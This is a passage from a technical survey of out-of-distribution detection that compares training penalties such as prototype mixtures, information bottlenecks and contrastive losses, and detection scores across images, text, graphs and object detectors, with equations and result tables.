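Lu, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Mixture of Prototypes for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, developed this idea in a method called PALM, with six prototypes per class. Its main loss replaces the single similarity in CIDER's compactness loss with a weighted sum:

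$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLE}} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\sum_{k} w_{i,k}^{y_i} \, e^{u_i^{\top} \mu_k^{y_i} / \tau}}{\sum_{c} \sum_{k} w_{i,k}^{c} \, e^{u_i^{\top} \mu_k^{c} / \tau}}$$

Here $\mu_k^c$ is prototype $k$ of class $c$, and $w_{i,k}^c$ is how strongly image $i$ belongs to it. Each training step has three parts:

1. The method computes the weights from the similarity between images and prototypes, while balancing them so that the images of a class do not all gather at one prototype. It then keeps only the five largest weights for each image.
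2. Each prototype moves slightly towards the images assigned to it, by a moving average with $\alpha = 0.999$.
3. Gradient descent updates the network, using the loss above and a contrastive loss that pulls prototypes of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart.

Trained on CIFAR-100 and scored with Mahalanobis distance, PALM had an average FPR95 of 28.0% and an average AUROC of 93.8% on the five datasets used to test CIDER. Its AUROC was 84.7% on Places365, where dispersion had hurt CIDER. With nearest-neighbour distance, which CIDER uses, PALM's average FPR95 was 30.2%, so most of the gain comes from training. PALM did worse with one prototype per class, which supports using several.

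The size of PALM's lead over CIDER is less certain. Lu and colleagues report an FPR95 of 40.9% for CIDER, six points better than Ming and colleagues reported, although both papers give the same figures for KNN+. On CIFAR-10, PALM's FPR95 was 15.0%, slightly worse than CIDER's 13.0%, and its AUROC was only 0.3 points higher.

Lu and colleagues also report that images lie closer to their nearest prototype under PALM than under CIDER. That is weak evidence of tighter clusters, because adding prototypes brings the nearest one closer even if no image moves.

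They also ran the OpenOOD benchmark. The table gives AUROC.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 88.0% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 77.8% |
| CIDER | 90.7% | 94.7% | 73.1% | 80.5% |
| PALM | 93.0% | 98.1% | 76.9% | 93.0% |

With CIFAR-100 as the training set, PALM gains 15 points over softmax confidence on far-OOD images. On near-OOD images, PALM loses 3 points and CIDER loses 7, so PALM's use of several prototypes recovers about half of CIDER's loss. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, both methods beat softmax confidence on near-OOD images as well. CIFAR-100 has more classes and finer distinctions between them. It also has far fewer images per class, so a tight cluster may be a poorer guide to what else belongs in the class.

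## What happens when a bottleneck is combined with contrastive or variance terms?

A bottleneck penalises information about the input, while an instance-level contrastive loss rewards it. The two are compatible if the bottleneck removes only information that the contrastive loss does not need. In experiments, adding a bottleneck to variance and covariance terms has mainly helped with far-OOD images, but it is unclear how much each term contributes.

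### Opposite pressures on the same information

Let $V$ and $V'$ be two randomly altered copies, or views, of one image, and let $Z$ and $Z'$ be their representations. The instance-level loss trains the network to pick out the matching view from $K$ candidates. If the other candidates come from independently chosen images, the average loss $\mathcal{L}$ sets a lower bound on what the two representations share:

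$$I(Z;Z') \geq \log K - \mathcal{L}$$

With 512 candidates, random guessing gives a contrastive loss of 9 bits. If training lowers the loss to 2 bits, the two representations share at least 7 bits. Any information $Z$ has about $Z'$ comes through its own view, $V$, so $Z$ must also contain at least 7 bits about $V$. VIB penalises this quantity, $I(Z;V)$, and a ten-class problem needs only about 3.3 bits. The contrastive loss therefore rewards the network for keeping details that VIB penalises.

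SupCon conflicts with the bottleneck much less, because its positives include different photographs of the same class, which may have little in common besides the class.

### Keeping what two views share

The multi-view information bottleneck, which Federici and colleagues proposed in 2020, resolves the conflict by dividing the information in two. Because $Z$ depends on $V'$ only through $V$,

$$I(Z;V) = I(Z;V') + I(Z;V \mid V')$$

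The information in $Z$ splits into information about the other view and information specific to its own view. The method raises the first and lowers the second. Fischer's Conditional Entropy Bottleneck uses the same split, with the class label in place of the other view.

Suppose each picture has three independent properties, each carrying one bit of information: the animal is a cat or a dog, its coat is striped or plain, and it faces left or right. If we randomly mirror each view during training, two views of the same picture share the species and coat but not the direction. A bottleneck trained on species labels needs to keep only the species. The multi-view bottleneck keeps the species and coat and discards the direction.

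The choice of alterations therefore determines which unfamiliar inputs the network can no longer detect. Alemi and colleagues' VIB network flagged mirrored shoes because nearly all the shoes in its training data pointed left. If training had mirrored pictures at random, an ideal multi-view bottleneck would have removed the direction the shoes pointed, which was the only sign that these shoes were unusual. Random recolouring could likewise make a lime look like a lemon to the network. Tack and colleagues saw a similar effect without a bottleneck, when SimCLR became worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs with rotated copies as positives.

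The view-specific part has a computable upper bound, the average divergence between the encoder's outputs for the two views:

$$I(Z;V \mid V') \leq \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(e(z \mid v) \,\|\, e(z \mid v'))\big]$$

If two views of a cat have means of $(2, 0)$ and $(2, 0.5)$ and all standard deviations are 0.5, this penalty is 0.5 nats. The VIB rates of the same views are 2.64 and 2.76 nats under a standard normal marginal, because VIB penalises encodings for lying far from the origin even when both views are encoded in nearly the same place.

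### Putting the noise back into VICReg and Barlow Twins

Barlow Twins is a method similar to VICReg. It computes the correlation $R_{ij}$ between dimension $i$ of one view's representation and dimension $j$ of the other's, over a batch, and minimises

$$\sum_i (1 - R_{ii})^2 + \lambda \sum_{i \neq j} R_{ij}^2$$

The first term makes the two views agree, and the second stops different dimensions from repeating each other.

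Researchers have derived both methods from information-theoretic objectives. For VICReg, the starting point is the bound

$$I(Z;V') \geq H(Z) + \mathbb{E}[\log q(z \mid z')]$$

The invariance term raises the second part. The variance and covariance terms stand in for the entropy $H(Z)$, which is hard to compute. But such derivations assume a random representation, while both methods use a deterministic one. Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Potential of Probabilistic Embeddings in Self-Supervised Learning*, restored the randomness. Their networks output a mean and a standard deviation for each dimension, and the loss becomes

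$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(e(z \mid v) \,\|\, m(z)) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(e(z \mid v') \,\|\, m(z))\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}$ is the invariance term and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$ contains the terms that prevent collapse. The last term is the ordinary VIB rate, averaged over the two views. It penalises both shared and view-specific information, so although the method is inspired by the multi-view bottleneck, it does not implement that bottleneck's penalty.

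In the VICReg version, the spread of a single input's representation depends on the invariance and variance terms as well as the rate. The invariance term shrinks the spread by penalising differences between noisy draws, while the variance term can increase it, because noise adds to the spread over the batch. Janiak and colleagues found that, as in plain VIB, the network becomes almost deterministic when $\beta$ is very small.

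### Scoring an input by its own spread

The random representation provides a novelty score that needs no labels, the average standard deviation over its $d$ dimensions:

$$s_\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{i=1}^{d} \sigma_i(x)$$

This score could avoid one weakness of the rate. If the encoder outputs the standard normal for an unfamiliar image, the rate is zero, but the spread is 1, which is high if familiar images have narrow distributions. However, no term in the loss requires unfamiliar images to have wide distributions.

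Janiak and colleagues trained ResNet-18 encoders on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and tested them on textures and on cropped and resized images from TinyImageNet and LSUN. The table shows average AUROC for VICReg with a standard normal marginal and noise added at the output of the projection head. They also tried the standard deviation of the spread across dimensions as a score. The entropy score requires a classifier trained on labels, while the other scores use only the representations.

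| Score | No noise | β = 0.00001 | β = 0.0001 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of class probabilities | 82.7% | 81.3% | 82.7% | 81.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 64.9% | 65.5% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
| Average spread | n/a | 67.1% | 75.3% | 75.3% |
| Variation in spread | n/a | 77.7% | 78.1% | 74.7% |

The average spread works better when the penalty is strong enough to keep some noise in the representation. It beats Mahalanobis distance at every setting but never works as well as the entropy of the noiseless network.

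The variation in spread gave the best result, 83.1% with Barlow Twins, which equalled the entropy of the same type of network and exceeded its softmax confidence of 80.3%. The 83.1% probably comes from the most favourable settings, because no combination of $\beta$ and marginal in the detailed results exceeds 80.5%. The average spread reached only 69.1% with Barlow Twins. With VICReg, however, it was slightly better than the variation in spread, so engineers without out-of-distribution examples to test on would not know which of the two to use.

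### Comparing whole distributions

A follow-up from 2024, *Enhancing out-of-distribution detection through stochastic embeddings in self-supervised learning* by Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, adds a nearest-neighbour score. It replaces the Euclidean distance to the $k$-th nearest training example $x_k$ with a KL divergence between the two distributions:

$$s_{\mathrm{KL}}(x) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(e(z \mid x_k) \,\|\, e(z \mid x))$$

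The next table gives AUROC for VICReg networks trained on CIFAR-10. The far-OOD column is the average over MNIST digits, house numbers, places and textures. Janiak and colleagues call these four sets "near" and the other two "far", the reverse of the usual convention.

| Score | Far-OOD average | CIFAR-100 (near) | TinyImageNet (near) | All six sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 79.4% | 79.9% | 80.0% | 79.6% |
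| Density under the marginal | 71.7% | 65.8% | 59.8% | 68.8% |
| Average spread | 80.2% | 73.0% | 76.9% | 78.4% |
| Nearest neighbour, Euclidean | 85.6% | 70.6% | 73.1% | 81.0% |
| Nearest neighbour, KL | 90.5% | 74.2% | 78.3% | 85.8% |

Janiak and colleagues highlight the 85.8%, compared with 79.6% for what they call the supervised baseline. The whole advantage comes from far-OOD images. On both near-OOD sets, softmax confidence does better than every label-free score in the table. The density under the marginal has the lowest average. Like the rate, it compares an input with one fixed distribution.

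The baseline is also weak. It appears to be a linear classifier on features learned without labels, and such classifiers were about 83% accurate on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC is 79.0% on house numbers and 79.9% on CIFAR-100, whereas the cross-entropy network of Tack and colleagues reached 88.6% and 85.8% with the same score. The KL score's AUROC is still higher than that network's on house numbers (97.2%) but far lower on CIFAR-100 (74.2%). The lack of labels does not fully explain the CIFAR-100 result, since Chen and colleagues' SimCLR network did far better there without them.

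### Noise, penalty or score?

The 2024 paper also reports results for networks without noise, which helps separate the effect of training from the effect of the score. The table gives average AUROC over the six sets for nearest-neighbour distance.

| Where the noise enters | VICReg, Euclidean | VICReg, KL | Barlow Twins, Euclidean | Barlow Twins, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 76.9% | n/a | 77.4% | n/a |
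| Encoder output | 81.0% | 85.8% | 76.2% | 81.3% |
| Projection head output | 79.6% | 78.5% | 80.8% | 77.4% |

For VICReg with noise at the encoder output, the new training adds 4.1 points and the KL score adds another 4.8. For Barlow Twins with noise in the same place, the new training subtracts 1.2 points and the KL score adds 5.1. When the noise enters at the projection head, the KL score is worse than Euclidean distance for both methods.

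The highlighted comparison takes each score from whichever of the two noisy networks gave the better result, so it omits the networks without noise. With VICReg, softmax confidence did best without noise, at 80.6%, and counting that result reduces the KL score's lead from 6.2 points to 5.2. With Barlow Twins, the lead shrinks to 0.1 points. The KL score reached 81.3%, and ODIN, which computes softmax confidence at a high temperature after slightly altering the input, reached 81.2% on the noiseless network.

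It is unclear why the KL score helps when it does. Janiak and colleagues included the Euclidean version to test whether the KL score makes use of the spread. But a wider distribution for the test input raises the score only when the two means are close. In one dimension, suppose a training example has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the test input's mean is 2 away from the training example's. The divergence is 8 nats if the test input's standard deviation is also 0.5, but only 2.3 nats if it is 1. The gain might instead come from giving more weight to dimensions with little noise, much as Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to directions with little variation.

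Neither paper isolates the effect of the bottleneck penalty. The noiseless networks lack both the noise and the penalty, and neither paper tests the penalty without the terms that prevent collapse. Varying $\beta$ shows that the strength of the penalty matters, but not what the penalty adds to VICReg's variance and covariance terms.

With VICReg, adding noise at the encoder output gave the best out-of-distribution detection but the worst classification accuracy. In networks trained on ImageNet, noise there lowered the accuracy of a linear classifier from 49.0% to 45.1%, while noise at the projection head lowered it only to 48.4%. Janiak and colleagues suggest that compressing at the encoder output removes general information that later tasks need.

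They tried to check this by estimating mutual information with an auxiliary network. For Barlow Twins, adding noise at the encoder output, with the strongest penalty they tried there, lowered the estimated information between a view and its encoder output from 3.37 to 3.08. It also raised the estimated information shared by the two views' final representations from 3.74 to 3.94. The multi-view bottleneck aims for both changes. However, two final representations cannot share more information than either encoder output contains about its own view, and the estimates exceed this limit both with noise (3.94 against 3.08) and without it (3.74 against 3.37). The estimates are therefore too unreliable to show that the method worked as intended.

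### When more regularisation hurts

Mitros and Mac Namee (2021), in *On the Importance of Regularisation & Auxiliary Information in OOD Detection*, asked directly whether adding regularisation improves detection. Their method has no information bottleneck. It compares familiar inputs with real outliers during training, and the extra regularisation is Monte Carlo dropout, which averages several predictions made with dropout. The first of their two losses is

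$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(y \mid x) + \lambda \cos(\mathbf{p}, \mathbf{p}_o)$$

where $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{p}_o$ are the outputs for a familiar input and an outlier. The paper defines both as maximum probabilities, but the cosine of two positive numbers is always 1, so the loss presumably uses the full vectors of class probabilities.

A positive $\lambda$ would reward confident predictions on outliers, and a negative one would reward uncertainty. This is because, with ten equally common classes and confident predictions on familiar inputs, the average cosine is 0.32 if the outlier's probabilities are all equal and 0.10 if one class gets all the probability. Mitros and Mac Namee describe the aim as widening the angle between the two outputs, which implies a positive value, but they also discuss $\lambda = -1$, which fits their detection results better.

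Their second loss, a ranking loss, combines a cosine term with a penalty that pushes the outlier's probabilities towards an even split. They also tested ordinary cross-entropy with what appears to be the same penalty. All the networks were Wide ResNet 28-10s, and the detection columns give AUROC for predictive entropy.

| Training | CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 → SVHN | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
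|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 86.3% | 78.3% | 81.5% | 77.4% |
| Cross-entropy, dropout | 89.9% | 80.7% | 85.6% | 78.4% |
| Even-split penalty | 95.7% | 68.7% | 100.0% | 62.3% |
| Cosine loss | 92.7% | 74.0% | 99.8% | 72.8% |
| Cosine loss, dropout | 93.6% | 68.3% | 99.0% | 64.0% |
| Ranking loss | 94.9% | 69.6% | 100.0% | 64.3% |
| Ranking loss, dropout | 96.6% | 69.5% | 99.8% | 60.4% |

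The near-perfect results on house numbers probably don't test the networks on unfamiliar inputs. Mitros (2022) explains in *Bayesian Neural Networks for Out of Distribution Detection*, a thesis covering the same experiments, that asterisks in the results mark the outlier sets used to train one of the rival methods. The marked sets are CIFAR-100 for networks trained on CIFAR-10, and house numbers for networks trained on CIFAR-100. If the new losses used the same outliers, as their scores suggest, only the CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 column tests the networks on a kind of image they hadn't seen in training. In that column, every network with an outlier term does worse than plain cross-entropy.

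Dropout improves detection by 2.4 points with plain cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10, but worsens it by 5.8 points with the cosine loss. Mitros and Mac Namee conclude that regularisation helps overall but that stronger regularisation may harm detection. A more specific explanation is the change in accuracy, since dropout also lowered the cosine network's accuracy by nearly nine points while slightly raising the ordinary network's. A network that no longer recognises its own classes well gives uncertain predictions on familiar images too, so entropy separates them less clearly from unfamiliar ones.

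The contrast term does not clearly help either. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, the even-split penalty alone beat the cosine loss by three points on CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, the cosine loss beat the even-split penalty by 5.3 points on CIFAR-10 but was still 4.2 points behind a network trained without outliers.

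## Do the gains carry over to text, graphs and object detection?

Training penalties have improved out-of-distribution detection in all three domains, but the gains range from almost nothing to more than 20 points of AUROC. In text and object detection, the choice of score and of the layer used to compute it often matters at least as much as the penalty.

### Text from a different task

A classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative might be given an unrelated text, such as a recipe. *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers* (Zhou, Liu and Chen, 2021) tests this kind of mismatch. The study used RoBERTa, a transformer network that had already learned general features from a large body of text, and fine-tuned it (continued its training) on one labelled dataset at a time. Two datasets contained film reviews (SST2 and IMDB), one contained questions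 of six types (TREC-10), and one contained newsgroup posts on 20 topics. The unfamiliar texts came from the other tasks and from four further datasets, including collections of sentences for translation.

Zhou and colleagues added contrastive losses based on class labels to ordinary cross-entropy. They used no altered copies of sentences, because deleting a word can reverse a sentence's meaning, whereas cropping a photograph rarely changes its class.

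They tried SupCon first, but like CIDER's compactness loss, it does little to tighten a class that is already well separated from the others. They designed a margin loss to keep tightening the classes. Leaving out constants, it adds two terms for each text $i$:

$$\frac{1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \lVert z_i - z_p \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{|N(i)|} \sum_{n \in N(i)} \max\big(0, \; \xi - \lVert z_i - z_n \rVert^2\big)$$

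$P(i)$ contains the texts of the same class in the batch and $N(i)$ the texts of other classes. The margin $\xi$ is the largest squared distance between any two texts of the same class. If $\xi = 4$, a text from another class adds 1 to the sum at a squared distance of 3 and nothing at 5. The attraction term is smallest when all texts of a class have the same representation. The whole loss would also be zero if every text had the same representation, so cross-entropy is needed to keep the classes apart.

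The table shows AUROC and then FPR95, averaged over the four training sets and five runs.

| Score | Cross-entropy | With SupCon | With margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 94.1% / 35.0% | 90.4% / 46.3% | 93.0% / 33.7% |
| Energy | 94.0% / 34.7% | 90.5% / 43.5% | 93.9% / 31.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 98.5% / 7.3% | 98.3% / 10.5% | 99.5% / 1.7% |

Switching from softmax confidence to Mahalanobis distance lowered FPR95 by 27.7 points without any contrastive training. The margin loss lowered it by another 5.6 points, about four fifths of which came from SST2, where FPR95 fell from 18.3% to 0.6%. SupCon made detection slightly worse.

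The choice of pretrained model also matters. With Mahalanobis distance and no contrastive loss, FPR95 was 21.5% for the smaller version of BERT (an earlier transformer) and 7.3% for the larger version of RoBERTa. Adding the margin loss to the smaller BERT lowered its FPR95 to 8.1%, about the same reduction as switching to the larger RoBERTa without the loss. The loss helped all four pretrained models that Zhou and colleagues tried.

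All these tests are far-OOD. Zhou and colleagues also ran a near-OOD test, in which they removed one class from the training data and tried to detect it. On newsgroup posts, the margin loss raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance from 77.2% to 78.5%. On questions, it raised the AUROC from 75.5% to 76.6% but worsened FPR95 from 56.1% to 61.3%. No combination of loss and score reached an AUROC of 80%.

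### Requests that a dialogue system does not support

A dialogue system recognises a fixed list of intents, such as checking a balance or booking a table. Unfamiliar inputs are requests for anything else, often in the same style. Zeng, He and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Discriminative Representations for Out-of-Domain Detection with Supervised Contrastive Learning*, trained an encoder with SupCon and then fine-tuned it with cross-entropy. They tested it on CLINC, a standard dataset of such requests, using a score based on a Gaussian fitted to each intent.

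They report recall, the share of unknown requests that the system flags, and F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of flagged requests that are unknown). Both measures depend on the threshold, so they are not comparable with AUROC. An LSTM is an older kind of neural network for text.

| Encoder | Training | Recall | F1 | Accuracy on known intents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Cross-entropy | 63.7% | 65.2% | 86.3% |
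| LSTM | SupCon, then cross-entropy | 66.8% | 67.7% | 87.0% |
| BERT | Cross-entropy | 64.2% | 66.2% | 88.1% |
| BERT | SupCon, then cross-entropy | 66.8% | 68.0% | 89.0% |

SupCon added 2.5 points of F1 to the LSTM and 1.9 to BERT, while replacing the LSTM with BERT added only 0.9. The loss contributed more than the pretrained model, although the film review results might suggest the opposite. Some of the gain may come from an extra stage of training that the cross-entropy networks did not have. The benefit was largest when labelled data were scarce. With a tenth of the training data, SupCon raised the LSTM's F1 from 42.2% to 50.1%.

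Zeng and colleagues did want altered copies as additional positives, and they made them by changing the network's numerical input instead of the words. They calculated the gradient $g$ of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that input and moved the input a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}$$

Adversarial augmentation scales the gradient to length $\epsilon$, so a gradient of $(3, 4)$ with $\epsilon = 1.5$ gives a shift of $(0.9, 1.2)$. The shifted request should keep its meaning but be harder to classify. The augmentation improved detection most with $\epsilon$ between 1 and 2, and large shifts made it less useful. SupCon also beat cross-entropy without the augmentation, but by less.

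A simpler alteration may work better. Wang and Mine (2024), in *One Stone, Four Birds*, encode each sentence twice with different random dropout, which gives two slightly different representations without changing the words. They report that in their earlier study this gave better detection than either attacking the embeddings or using no altered copies.

It is unclear why SupCon helped with dialogue requests but not in Zhou and colleagues' tests. The two papers differ in the kind of unfamiliar text, the use of altered copies, and whether they applied SupCon before cross-entropy or alongside it. Zhou and colleagues' tests also left much less room for improvement, since Mahalanobis distance already had an AUROC above 98%.

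### Modelling the text as well as the label

Like an image classifier, a text classifier trained only on labels can ignore details that could reveal an unfamiliar input. *VI-OOD* (Zhan, Liu and Wu, 2024) addresses this by training the network to model the joint probability of the text and its label, $p(x, y)$, instead of only the probability of the label given the text.

Their model assumes that a hidden representation $z$ generates both the text and the label, so

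$$p(x, y) = \int q(y \mid z) \, q(x \mid z) \, m(z) \, dz$$

This integral is intractable. Multiplying and dividing the integrand by the encoder's distribution $e(z \mid x)$ turns it into an average over representations drawn from the encoder. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, which gives a lower bound:

$$\log p(x, y) \geq \mathbb{E}[\log q(y \mid z)] + \mathbb{E}[\log q(x \mid z)] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(e(z \mid x) \,\|\, m(z))$$

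Without the middle term, maximising this bound is the same as minimising the VIB loss with $\beta = 1$. The middle term rewards the network for reconstructing the text from its representation. Unlike VIB, this objective can therefore favour keeping details that do not help predict the label. Jeong and colleagues' bottleneck for images also included reconstruction, but it could store the extra details in a second representation.

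According to Zhan and colleagues, words are a poor reconstruction target because their embeddings lack context. Their decoder instead reconstructs a learned weighted sum of the vectors from all the transformer's layers. Strictly, the training objective is then no longer a bound on the probability of the text. Without some constraint on the weights, training could also make the task trivial by setting them all to zero.

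They chose this target after a pilot experiment with the larger RoBERTa, fine-tuned on film reviews and tested on newsgroup posts. They computed four common scores from each of its 24 layers. All four detected the posts best from the middle layers, roughly the ninth to the thirteenth, and less well from the last. Softmax confidence did very well around layer 13 but much worse at the last layer. This supports the idea that the final layers lose information useful for detection, although the pilot used only one pair of datasets.

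Zhan and colleagues report that their training method improves several existing detection scores, especially Mahalanobis distance. The pilot results also suggest a remedy that needs less computation, which is to score a middle layer of an ordinary classifier. Pretraining may already provide much of what the penalty is meant to protect. Zhan and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Uppaal and colleagues, which found that detection can get worse as supervised fine-tuning continues.

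### Nodes in a graph

In a graph of research papers, each node is a paper, its features describe the text, and its links are citations. A graph neural network classifies a node by combining its features with those of its neighbours. A node can therefore be unfamiliar because of its features, its links or the combination, as when a paper has an ordinary abstract but very unusual citations. Many of these cases are covariate shifts, with no new class involved.

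Wang, Qiu and Huang (2026), in *What Information Matters?*, argue that ordinary training lets a network rely on features alone or links alone, so it misses a change in the other. Their method, TIDE, divides the information about the label $Y$ in the features $X$ and the links $A$ into three components:

$$I(X, A; Y) = I(Z; Y) + I(X; Y \mid Z) + I(A; Y \mid Z)$$

The joint component, $I(Z; Y)$, is what the main representation $Z$ captures from features and links together. The other two are what the features and the links each add once $Z$ is known.

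Wang and colleagues' condition, that features and links are independent given $Z$, is not enough to guarantee the equation. Suppose each node has one feature bit and one link bit, both independent coin flips, and its label records whether they differ. Neither bit alone gives any information about the label, but together they determine it. If $Z$ is empty, the condition holds, but the left-hand side is 1 bit and the right-hand side is 0 bits. So the equation can fail for the kind of interaction between features and links that the method is meant to capture, unless $Z$ already contains it. The decomposition is better seen as a motivation for the loss than as an exact account of it.

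In practice, TIDE trains three networks. One sees features and links and produces $Z$, one sees only features and produces $V$, and one sees only links and produces $Q$. The objective is

$$\max \; \mathrm{IB}_Z + \mathrm{IB}_V + \mathrm{IB}_Q - \lambda \, I(A; X \mid Z) - \alpha_1 I(Z; V) - \alpha_2 I(Z; Q) - \alpha_3 I(V; Q)$$

Each $\mathrm{IB}$ term is an ordinary VIB objective for one network. The term with $\lambda$ trains $Z$ to capture what features and links share. The last three terms penalise overlap in the information the networks encode, so that information found in only one input ends up in $V$ or $Q$. After training, only the network for $Z$ is used.

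TIDE uses energy rather than the rate as its novelty score. It also mixes each node's energy with the average energy of its neighbours, a technique from an earlier detector called GNNSafe. If the node's own energy and its neighbours' average are weighted equally, a node with an energy of −2 and two neighbours at −8 and −10 gets a new energy of −5.5.

The next table shows AUROC as the parts of TIDE are added one at a time. The first row is GNNSafe, which uses the same score with ordinary training. Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed are citation graphs whose unfamiliar nodes are mostly artificial. In the Twitch data, the unfamiliar nodes are users from other regions, and in the last column they are papers from other years.

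| Training | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | Twitch | Papers by year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.2% | 84.9% | 93.8% | 66.3% | 70.6% |
| VIB | 95.2% | 91.5% | 96.6% | 73.5% | 72.2% |
| VIB and independence term | 95.2% | 92.0% | 96.9% | 87.6% | 72.7% |
| Full TIDE | 95.6% | 92.3% | 97.4% | 89.7% | 72.7% |

Plain VIB improves detection on all five graphs, by 4.4 points on average. VIB usually did worse than this on colour photographs, and the choice of detection score may be part of the reason. In the image experiments, VIB did badly on house numbers when the rate was the score, but well when the score was based on class probabilities. Without mixing energies between neighbours, VIB still raised AUROC from 83.1% to 86.9% on Cora and from 51.2%, about chance, to 70.6% on Twitch.

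The decomposition adds 16 points over VIB on Twitch, but less than one on the other four graphs. Wang and colleagues suggest that features and links are more strongly correlated on Twitch than in the artificial data. FPR95 on Twitch averages 46.6% but varies widely between regions, with a spread of 26 points.

DeGEM, a specialised method that models energies over several steps in the graph, is a stronger baseline than GNNSafe. When the unfamiliar nodes had altered links, TIDE had a higher AUROC than DeGEM on Cora (95.2% against 92.0%) and Pubmed (97.3% against 95.4%). When they had altered features, DeGEM had the higher AUROC on Cora (98.7% against 97.9%) and Pubmed (99.6% against 97.4%).

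Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that the bottleneck widens the entropy gap between familiar and unfamiliar nodes, but it does not guarantee a gap. They state that the label-irrelevant information in the representation goes to zero for familiar nodes and is at least as large for unfamiliar ones. It could therefore be zero for both, so the case for VIB on graphs rests on the measurements.

### Unknown objects in a scene

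An object detector draws boxes around objects and assigns each box a class. If it was trained on horses but not zebras, it may label a zebra as a horse with high confidence. The task is to flag that box while accepting the others in the same picture.

*TIB* (Wu and Deng, 2024) applies a bottleneck to detecting unknown objects in two streams. One is a standard information bottleneck on the features of a familiar image. The other, a "Reverse Information Bottleneck", is meant to help make up for the lack of unknown objects in the training data. If reversing the objective means keeping what the standard bottleneck would discard, the second stream could supply artificial outliers, though these might resemble background more than a real unknown animal.

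*Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) includes several other methods that retrain the detector in its comparison, but not TIB. The detectors learned the classes of PASCAL-VOC (everyday objects) or BDD100K (street scenes). The unfamiliar boxes came from MS-COCO and OpenImages images that contain none of those classes.

With Faster R-CNN, a common object detector, retraining had at best a modest advantage over nearest-neighbour distance on the unchanged detector. Averaged over the four pairs of datasets, nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 86.9%. VOS, which trains on artificial outliers, reached 87.6%, and Tack and colleagues' contrastive method with rotated images reached 84.2%. Softmax confidence reached 79.4%.

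A second detector, Deformable DETR, allows a more direct test. SIREN trains object representations to cluster tightly by class on a sphere, using the same von Mises–Fisher model as CIDER. The numbers below are AUROC, and the first two rows use nearest-neighbour distance with and without SIREN's training.

| Training and score | VOC → COCO | VOC → OpenImages | BDD → COCO | BDD → OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
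| Ordinary, nearest neighbour | 59.5% | 57.1% | 87.6% | 91.6% |
| SIREN, nearest neighbour | 79.0% | 75.4% | 86.1% | 89.2% |
| Rotated negatives, own score | 55.1% | 51.4% | 77.9% | 76.4% |
| Ordinary, PLUM | 90.7% | 95.1% | 93.0% | 95.8% |

SIREN's training adds 18 to 19 points on everyday objects but loses about 2 on street scenes. Peng, Dong and Ong (2026) observe in *Learning Latent Concepts for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Objects* that methods differ less on Faster R-CNN than on DETR-family detectors, so the choice of detector can change how useful a penalty appears.

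The last row is PLUM, the method that Lee, Park and Kang propose. It needs no retraining. It takes features from the last layer of the general image network, before the layers that exist only to recognise the known classes, and computes a Mahalanobis distance. It then ranks each box only against familiar boxes of similar size that match it in whether they touch the edge of the image. This matters because small or cut-off boxes can look unusual even when they contain a familiar object.

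In Faster R-CNN trained on everyday objects, Mahalanobis distance needed both ranking by size and border and a move to an earlier layer to work well. Its average AUROC was 58.5% from a late layer without the ranking, 65.0% with the ranking alone, 74.2% with the earlier layer alone, and 93.0% with both. Like the middle layers of RoBERTa, the earlier layer kept information that was much harder to use in later layers.

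*DualMem* (2026) describes a similar loss of information in open-world detectors, which are supposed to report unknown objects as well as known ones. These detectors give each box an objectness score, meant to show whether it contains an object. In three detectors, the scores of unknown objects and background overlapped by 77% to 95%, while the fuller representations of the same boxes separated the two groups much better.

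This benchmark may partly measure photographic style. The familiar and unfamiliar objects come from different collections, so a detector can score well by recognising the collection. Lee, Park and Kang tested this with boxes that contained no object. Even on these boxes, PLUM distinguished PASCAL-VOC from OpenImages with an AUROC of 73.5%, against an ideal of 50%. For the other three pairs, its AUROC was within 6 points of 50%. They also cite an earlier finding that the advantage of VOS largely disappears when familiar and unfamiliar objects come from the same collection.

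### Effect sizes side by side

The next table includes only comparisons that change the training and keep the type of score fixed.

| Test | Added training | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text from other tasks | Margin loss | 98.5% → 99.5% | 7.3% → 1.7% |
| Newsgroup posts, one topic missing | Margin loss | 77.2% → 78.5% | 74.1% → 72.7% |
| Graph, Cora | VIB | 91.2% → 95.2% | 50.5% → 22.2% |
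| Graph, Twitch | Full TIDE | 66.3% → 89.7% | 81.2% → 46.6% |
| Graph, papers by year | Full TIDE | 70.6% → 72.7% | 87.9% → 83.7% |
| Objects, VOC → COCO | SIREN | 59.5% → 79.0% | 94.7% → 64.0% |
| Objects, BDD → COCO | SIREN | 87.6% → 86.1% | 54.1% → 54.8% |

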